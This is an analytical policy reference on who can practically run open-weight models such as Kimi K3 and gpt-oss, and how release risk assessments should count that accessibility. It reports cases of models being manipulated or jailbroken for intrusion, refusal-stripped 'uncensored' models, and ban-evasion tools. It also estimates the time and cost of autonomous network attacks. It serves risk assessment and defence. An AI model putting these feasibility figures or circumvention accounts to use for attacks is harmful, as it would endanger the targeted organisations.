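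The table estimates what an illustrative job of each kind would need. The small model has 8 billion weights and runs at the maximum speed possible on a machine with 800 GB a second of memory bandwidth. The compressed K3 is hellohazime's 441 GB version, running on one Mac.

| Job | Small model at home | Compressed K3 on a 512 GB Mac | Host | Rented accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 technical answers of 10,000 tokens | 40 minutes, but weak on specialist facts | 2 days | $7.50 with K3 | $110 for K3 on eight B300s |
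| A million messages of 200 tokens | 12 days | 2 years | $460 with Kimi K2 | One chip and a small model would do |
| One 100-million-token attack on a network | Would probably fail | 5 days | $57 with K3 | Under $300 for K3 on eight B300s |

Slow hardware barely hinders someone who wants technical advice. A 64 GB laptop that streams K3's experts from disk could generate the 50 answers in about 17 days, and someone who spends months planning an attack can wait that long. Poor answer quality is a bigger obstacle, since small models and heavily compressed ones tend to lack specialist facts. The laptop version keeps every expert, so it may retain most of K3's knowledge, though nobody appears to have tested this.

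Mass output hardly needs a frontier model, and sometimes it needs very little generated text. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, recovered the logs of an operator who used an AI agent to build and run a bulk-mail system with tens of millions of contact records. Every test message was the same privacy notice under one of five rotating subject lines. The agent mainly did programming and repairs, which require a capable model but not a large volume of output.

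### How long would 100 million tokens take?

Slow machines seem to rule out misuse that requires long autonomous work. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated company network. That many tokens would take 58 days at 20 tokens a second, and almost 16 years at 0.2 tokens a second, the reported speed of one heavily pruned K3.

These figures are far too high because they treat every token as output. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so most of its tokens are input. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replayed on K3, the median turn had 142,000 input tokens. If the model writes 1,400 tokens per turn, about 1% of the total is output.

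Reading is also much faster than writing, because the machine can process many input tokens in one pass through the weights but writes only one token per pass. The 512 GB Mac reads 47 tokens a second and writes 3, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Software that keeps its record of the earlier conversation doesn't have to read that part again. So:

time = output ÷ writing speed + new input ÷ reading speed

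The table applies this to 1 million output tokens and 99 million input tokens. The last row assumes that only 4% of the input is new, which is the share at one of K3's hosts.

| Assumption | Writing at 20 tokens/s | At 3 tokens/s | At 0.2 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes all 100 million | 58 days | 386 days | 16 years |
| It writes 1% and reads the rest 15 times as fast | 4.4 days | 29 days | 440 days |
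| The same, but only 4% of the input is new | 18 hours | 5 days | 73 days |

K3 reasons at length before it answers, so its output share could well be higher. If it were 5%, the slowest machine would need about ten months. A heavily compressed model would also make more mistakes and use tokens correcting them. Even so, a patient attacker with a large workstation could finish an attempt in days or weeks.

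Ten machines can attack ten companies at once, or make ten attempts on the same one, but they can't carry out step 20 of an intrusion before step 19 has succeeded. A slow attack also gives the victim longer to notice it or install a fix.

### What offenders use

In most of the cases that AI laboratories and security firms described in threat-intelligence reports in 2025 and 2026, the offenders used commercial services. A Chinese state-sponsored group and a malware developer, for example, needed no accelerators of their own. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attempting to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases (Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025)). The developer used a paid coding tool from ByteDance to write VoidLink, an advanced malware framework of over 88,000 lines, in under a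 week (Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026)).

Providers ban such customers when they find them, so offenders have built ways to regain access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that register accounts automatically, pool many accounts behind one connection and exploit free trials. Criminal products often resell access to the same providers' models. The security firm Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT, which scammers have rented since 2023 to write phishing pages and scripts, has moved towards wrapping jailbroken commercial models.

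Evidence on models that offenders run themselves is mixed. Check Point found criminals of all skill levels trying them in early 2026 to avoid bans and moderation, but most were disappointed. One model they installed has 33 billion weights, which take up 16.5 GB at 4 bits each and fit on a gaming graphics card. Forum members estimated that a good setup would cost $5,000 to $50,000, and a seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". *Dark AI*, by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, reports that none of the most popular uncensored models could produce a ready-to-use tool. The models sped up routine work for experts but did not make up for a novice's lack of skill.

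Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the first half of 2026. Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums and chat channels, argues that offenders now have the skill to run their own models on private machines without asking for help in public. That may be right, and it would explain why outsiders see little of this activity. But offenders would also stop asking for help if their commercial accounts were working well, and Flashpoint's summary doesn't give the size of the local models.

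ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* has evidence for both views. ThreatDown, a security company, searched Hugging Face for five labels, such as "uncensored", that publishers use for models with the refusals removed. After merging duplicates, it counted 6,644 models with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Publishers choose these labels themselves, and many people want an uncensored model for fiction or security testing, so the count is a better measure of supply than of crime. ThreatDown also examined criminal AI services and found that they mostly repackaged mainstream models.

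The cost of hardware does little to hold back people who make sexual abuse images of children, because image generators are generally much smaller than frontier language models. Casper's 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. The charity found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own machines, where nobody can moderate or detect the output.

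### Open models through somebody else's computers

Offenders can also use an open-weight model without running it themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented one such case in unusual detail after the attacker's AI agent accidentally put his whole working directory on the internet. The attacker, who worked alone in Zhuhai, China, had connected the agent to DeepSeek's own paid service. He had also tried American models, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked his requests, and the company disabled an account it linked to him.

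The agent's work shows how an attacker might ration inference. In one session it found 25,209 possible targets in China, sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three with a vulnerable version. Unit 42 thinks the agent probably narrowed its targets to save computing power. None of the autonomous attacks succeeded, because the targets' settings blocked them, but the operator stole data from three organisations through manual attacks. His case is evidence that inference costs can limit how many targets an attack reaches, though a better model or weaker targets could have changed the result.

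State-backed groups seem to choose open models partly for their price. Chinese state hackers have more than doubled their volume of attacks with AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of an August Bloomberg report. Taiwanese researchers found that the hackers mostly use DeepSeek, which is less capable than its rivals but cheaper to run and less likely to refuse. The Israeli firm Dream reported in August that suspected Chinese hackers had used open models in a largely autonomous attack on Taiwan's government (CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*). Such cases are still unusual, and Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled malware activity in the first half of the year added AI to existing methods.

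Newer open models may attract more criminals. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it is to get round its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

All these reports probably understate local use, by an unknown amount. Laboratories can see misuse of their own services, and Cisco Talos worked from logs that cloud-based coding tools leave behind, but nobody has a comparable record for a model on a private server.

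### What stops each kind of offender

A person with a laptop can't run K3 at a useful speed, but an account with a host costs a few dollars. Lack of skill is a more important barrier than hardware. Cisco Talos found that novices could get AI to build malicious tools that technically worked but had trouble fixing or improving them, while experts built highly effective ones. The host is also a barrier if it filters requests.

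Speed is the main limit for an enthusiast with a 512 GB workstation, which would run a compressed K3 at three tokens a second. That is fast enough to get private technical advice or run one long attack at a time. Serving other people would be impractical, although Check Point saw a few owners of smaller local models offering to generate forbidden text for others.

Money is a minor obstacle for a criminal group that already profits from fraud or extortion. The group needs a cloud company that will take it as a customer and someone who can set up the rented accelerators. Many groups will find it simpler to pay about $50 a week for GhostGPT, an AI service sold to criminals, and accept the risk that its provider logs their prompts or cuts them off.

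A company can afford any of these options, and it is also the easiest of these users to sue or prosecute. The law and concern for its reputation restrain it far more than the price of chips does, and it is the most likely to worry about breaching a licence.

Hardware doesn't stop a state-backed team from running K3, but it affects how many attacks the team can run at once, which would explain why Chinese groups prefer a cheaper model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code supports this, since the model behind it was closed.

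### Does today's cost matter if the release is permanent?

There is a reasonable argument that computing costs will keep misuse small. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls its general form the "Big Compute" paradigm. On this view, powerful models need so much computing that few organisations can build and run them, and their data centres are hard to hide, so governments can concentrate on a small number of companies. By the same reasoning, most people who want to misuse K3 have to go through a host or a cloud company, which can refuse them. The disappointment that Check Point found on criminal forums and the Zhuhai operator's rationing both fit this view.

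Kembery doubts that the paradigm will last, because small models, open weights and decentralised training all weaken it. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

Critics of open release add that nobody can take the weights back. More people will therefore be able to use them as hardware gets cheaper. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, although OpenAI had first fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Users can often remove the safeguards built into open weights, so a developer can't rely on them to prevent misuse as the number of users grows.

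Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of the irreversibility argument on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. His statement on Anthropic's website responds to the industry letter defending open weights and to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban. Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he argues that open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is hard to add guardrails or monitor use, and because released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He says banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

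Amodei never suggests that the cost of running a model will limit misuse. He does want to limit computing power at the training stage, by keeping advanced chips from China so that its developers can't overtake American ones.

The irreversibility argument has a weak point when applied to K3, which has not itself become cheaper to run. Old capabilities get cheaper mainly because developers release smaller models that match the older ones, and they would probably have done so without K3. K3 does speed this up, since its licence lets anyone train smaller models from it. Its release therefore matters most if K3 is the first open model with a dangerous ability, and less if an equivalent would have followed within months.

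How much that head start matters depends on the harm. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one takes years. That help would require only a few long answers, which a laptop can already produce, so computing costs would offer almost no protection, and it would matter a great deal that the release can't be undone.

A delay is more useful against hacking because defenders can fix flaws in the meantime, but people disagree about whether attackers or defenders move faster. Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On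 safety, it didn’t*). If Papadatos is right, a few months' delay from expensive hardware protects well-run software companies much more than hospitals.

Neither argument applies much to mass fraud and spam. Models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can already write the messages, and they would still be available if K3 were withheld.

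## How should a release risk assessment count accessibility?

Developers and governments publish risk assessments of open-weight models. Most measure what a model can do once it is running, and few cover who could run it. Leaving this out means assessing Kimi K3, which needs a server full of accelerators, much like a model that runs on a laptop.

### What existing assessments count

The 2024 NTIA report advised the US government to monitor open weights closely but not restrict them for now. Its policy chapter, *Recommendations*, proposes that officials collect evidence, compare indicators of risk with thresholds, and act when an indicator crosses one. Officials would track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. They would also consider how many people and organisations use a model, one of ten factors NTIA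 lists. Neither measure shows who could run a model that is about to come out, because the runway ends when somebody publishes the weights and nobody can count users before then.

In 2024, public comments quoted in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* put the runway anywhere from six months to a year and a half. Hugging Face commented that the runway's length would depend on a model's usefulness and cost, which is closer to the idea of practical accessibility.

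The appendix to the full report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, applies the method to one risk, that AI helps somebody build a weapon. An assessor rates two things on four-level scales: how much specialist training a person needs to build the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. Each of the 16 combinations comes with suggested responses. If someone with a master's degree could do it using materials from specialist suppliers that face no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law tightly controls those suppliers, the government doesn't need to act.

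This grid assumes that anyone with the right training can already use the model. For a model like K3, it would help to add a question about how little an hour of private use can cost. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report, as Özcan and colleagues note, so the government may never have adopted the monitoring plan.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a more general test. Anyone who claims that open models increase a particular risk should:

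1. name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could reduce it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* checks seven published studies against its six-step framework for assessing risk and finds six of them incomplete. Its own examples show how much hardware can matter. For fake sexual images of real people, it finds a considerable marginal risk and concludes that stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible, because many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook. For automated searches for software flaws, it finds a low marginal risk, partly because there were no known cases of attackers using an open model successfully.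 The second finding is now outdated because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, but an assessor following the six steps would still find the new evidence. The framework includes attackers' resources and assumptions about falling inference costs, but it gives no method for estimating either.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it on biology questions with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles. The biology version generally scored highest among the open-weight models, but it scored below OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own tests. The hacking version barely improved, and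 no model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The attacker in this study is assumed to have engineering skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. That is sensible for a worst case, but it leaves open how many people could run the finished model. Wallace and colleagues discuss inference costs only once, when they estimate that the model would solve about 75% of professional-level puzzles with 367 attempts at each. A well-resourced group could afford this when searching code offline, but so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

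They also list ease of inference among the factors they did not measure, which matters for gpt-oss. They judged the added risk small partly because other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, already scored about as well on most biology tests. But R1 takes up about 670 GB as released and K2 at least 500 GB at 4 bits, whereas gpt-oss-120b takes up 65 GB. Its release may have given people with a single accelerator an ability that previously required several.

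CAISI, the US government's testing centre, mainly compares a new model's abilities with those of earlier American closed models. It combines results from many tests into one score, on a scale described in the K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI:

ratio of the odds of solving a task = 10^(difference in score ÷ 400)

A model 200 points ahead has about three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. It found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but the way K3 was hosted limited which tests the two institutes could run. The K3 assessment includes no estimate of running costs or users.

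CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek reported that downloads of the company's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January of that year. This shows growing interest, but the figure combines all of DeepSeek's models, so it doesn't separate downloads of the 671-billion-weight R1 from downloads of the small versions that run on a laptop.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered release system in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety. The proposal dates from July 2025 and circulated as a preprint from February 2026. Most models would still be released openly. If a model exceeded safety thresholds but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Others could work with the model in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues also argue that assessors shouldn't treat the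 most downloaded open models alike, because some are about 400 times larger than others. However, they use size as a rough guide to capability, not to how hard a model is to run.

The Manhattan Institute's more recent *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting American laboratories cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

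Tse and colleagues come closest to counting access. Their framework considers where people will deploy a model, who might misuse it, the most a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The answers place the model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (no release). Tse and colleagues group attackers by resources but don't work out which groups could run a particular model. Zhang proposes an attacker profile that also covers the attacker's time horizon and would work like the analysis plan medical researchers register before a trial.

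| Assessment | Who can run the model? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Counts users after release | Measures how far open models trail closed ones |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Asks for attackers' resources, gives no figures | Asks about future inference costs, gives no forecast |
| Wallace and colleagues | Assumes one well-funded attacker | No estimate |
| CAISI | Download growth for DeepSeek, no estimate for K3 | Compares abilities with earlier closed models |
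| Özcan and colleagues | Decides who may download | Stages without dates |
| Tse and colleagues | Groups attackers by resources | Stages without dates |

### A worked estimate

The estimate below is this reference's own illustration, and no agency or developer uses it. It covers K3, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day and under the same licence as gpt-oss-120b. Before release, a developer knows a model's total and active weights, its precision and its licence, but has to forecast the number of hosts, the smallest usable copy and the rental price.

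1. Decide whether any company will host the model. One host is enough to open it to anyone with an account. More hosts lower the price and make it harder for any one of them to keep a customer out.
2. Forecast the smallest usable copy. All three models come in roughly 4-bit form, so the estimate borrows the ratio for Kimi K2.6, which shrank from 610 GB to about 350 GB, or 57% of its released size.
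3. Find the cheapest machine that holds the model and writes at least three tokens a second, enough for a 10,000-token answer in under an hour. The active weights determine the speed.
4. For the one-year forecast, assume that a model a tenth of the size will have similar benchmark scores, in line with the trend in *Small models, big threats*.

| Input | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
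| Total weights | 2.8 trillion | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Active weights | 104 billion | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Size as released | 1,560 GB | 65 GB | About 14 GB |
| Licence terms for hosts | Agreement needed above $20 million in group revenue | No special terms | No special terms |
| Expected hosts | Several at once, without the largest clouds | Many | Many |
| Forecast smallest usable copy | 895 GB | 37 GB | 8 GB |
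| Rent for the released version | $64 to $87 an hour | About $2 an hour | About $1 an hour |

Anyone with an account and a few dollars can use all three models through a host at 7 days, 30 days and a year. According to the Manhattan Institute brief, competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, so hosted access should also get cheaper. The models differ in who can run a private copy.

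| Model | After 7 days | After 30 days | After a year | Smaller model with similar scores after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Teams that can set up a large server | Also teams with eight H200s ($34 an hour), using a compressed copy | Much the same teams, unless rents fall | One B300, about $11 an hour |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone who can rent one accelerator or has a PC with about 80 GB of memory | Also owners of PCs with about 48 GB | The same people | Most gaming cards |
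| gpt-oss-20b | Owners of a 16 GB gaming card | Also owners of 12 GB cards | The same people | Possibly a phone |

Home users can run gpt-oss-120b because it reads only 2.6 GB of weights per token. A desktop computer whose ordinary memory moves 80 GB a second could generate up to about 30 tokens a second. The last column is the least certain because the tenfold trend probably overstates how fast useful agents will shrink. The trend comes from benchmark scores, and small models tend to lack specialist knowledge.

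### Checking the estimate

The estimate mostly matches what happened with K3. Several outside hosts sold access to it from the first day, while the largest American clouds were still negotiating a month later. The forecast size for the compressed copy was 895 GB, and Unsloth's largest 2-bit version is 861 GB. Private copies have appeared where the estimate placed them. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, and the security company Irregular tested a copy it hosted itself for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Moonshot AI's model card on Dell's Hugging Face portal lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with B300s.

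The estimate did not include the pruned 441 GB version that fits on one Mac, so it left out patient enthusiasts who don't need Chinese or Japanese. K3 has no public download figures to compare with the forecast. Anyone who fills in the table in December 2026 already knows much of the answer, especially the number of hosts. A fair test would need a forecast written before a release.

The gpt-oss models have better download data. The 10.3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b in 90 days fit the forecast of wide private access from the start. By 23 May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, and gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million. The estimate ranks the two correctly, but gaming cards are far more common than 80 GB accelerators, so the gap should be much larger if downloads tracked the number of people able to run each model. Automated requests and repackaged copies probably explain part of this mismatch.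 The estimate can indicate which groups gain access, but it can't predict download counts.

A risk assessment should count how much a release changes what each group can do. K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the simulated network attack, so anyone with a host account could use a better open-weight model for such attacks, although Moonshot's own service already offered K3. Teams with a large server gained the same ability without a host watching. Owners of a gaming card gained nothing directly. An assessor would repeat this comparison for each kind of misuse, because different kinds need very different amounts of computing power.

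### If weights can't be recalled, why count the first month?

Some people would object that a forecast for day 7 is a distraction, because developers can never take published weights back and so only eventual access matters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that this irreversibility calls for a more thorough assessment before release, including of how easily people could remove the safeguards and distribute an uncensored version.

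However, a single gaming card may not be able to hold K3's own weights for decades. The memory of the largest gaming card grew by a third between the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025. At that pace, one card would hold K3's 1,560 GB in about 30 years. Home users will get K3's abilities much sooner from smaller models.

Large models are easier to control than small ones. NTIA's *Background* notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal tools such as takedown requests. A court or regulator can reach a cloud company more easily than the owners of thousands of home computers.

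Delay also has a value of its own if defenders use the time. Suppose they fix half of the remaining weaknesses in every period of a given length:

share still exposed = 0.5^(delay ÷ time to fix half)

The three repair speeds in the table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the harm.

| Delay | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every six months | Half fixed every five years |
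|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 71% | 94% | 99% |
| Four months | 6% | 63% | 95% |
| One year | Under 0.1% | 25% | 87% |

The first column might describe a software company that updates its systems quickly, the second a hospital, and the third defences against a new pathogen. An assessment of hacking risk should therefore give significant weight to the first months, but the objection is largely right for biological weapons.

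Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said it was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but the list protects users only after the projects publish fixes and users install them.

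By the table's figures, even fast defenders would fix only 29% of their weaknesses in two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Hardware requirements also gave defenders little extra time, since GLM-5.3 probably runs on the same machines as GLM-5.2.

### What if a smaller model follows?

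Distillation can bring some of a large model's abilities to people who could not run the original. This happened with DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues cite uncensored versions of its distilled models with 8 and 14 billion weights, both of which fit on a gaming graphics card. K3's licence also allows distillation.

An accessibility estimate based only on K3's own size would miss this, so the worked estimate has a separate column for smaller models. That column's forecast is crude and doesn't show which abilities would carry over. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, post-training method, architecture, tools or form of release changes. A small model trained on K3 would call for new tests under that recommendation, but an outsider who publishes one has no obligation to run them.

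An assessor also has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the original release. People can train small models on the outputs of closed models too, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing, so withholding K3's weights would have slowed the spread of its abilities but not stopped it. With the weights published, anyone who can run K3 on a private server can generate as many training examples as they want, and no company can block their account. A reasonable assessment would count how many months sooner the smaller model arrives because of the release.

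Small increases in estimated accessibility can add up across releases, just as small increases in marginal risk can. Each new small model can look harmless compared with the last one, while the cheapest machine that can do something dangerous keeps getting cheaper. Assessors should therefore also record the price of the cheapest capable machine for each dangerous task and compare it from year to year.

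### Could developers game the estimate?

If assessors gave large models a lower risk score, a developer could release a huge one and claim that hardly anyone can run it. The worked estimate limits this loophole by counting hosted access separately. K3 is 24 times as large as gpt-oss-120b, yet anyone with an account could use either within a week of release. To get a lower score, a developer would have to keep hosts from offering the model, which is hard. K3's licence delayed the largest clouds, but smaller hosts sold access to it from the first day.

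Using the forecast compressed copy instead of the released file also prevents a developer from making a model look less accessible by publishing its weights at 16 bits. The model would then look four times as demanding as a 4-bit copy with nearly the same quality. Zhang's proposal would help too, because a developer that has to name the attacker's budget and equipment before testing can't choose an attacker with few resources after seeing the results.

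A developer can avoid a fixed size limit by making a smaller model. The executive order behind the NTIA report covered models with tens of billions of weights, but NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B was already beating the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Such a limit can therefore miss small, capable models, which are the kind that most people can run.

Officials may also treat such forecasts as more certain than they are. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. By that standard, a guess about how many companies will host a model is not enough to block its release. The article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented decision before release. A developer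 could include its accessibility forecast in that document, then publish the actual hosts, compressed copies and rental prices after 7 and 30 days. If access had spread faster than expected, it would be too late to withdraw the weights, but the developer could still delay its next model, and hosts could screen their customers more carefully.
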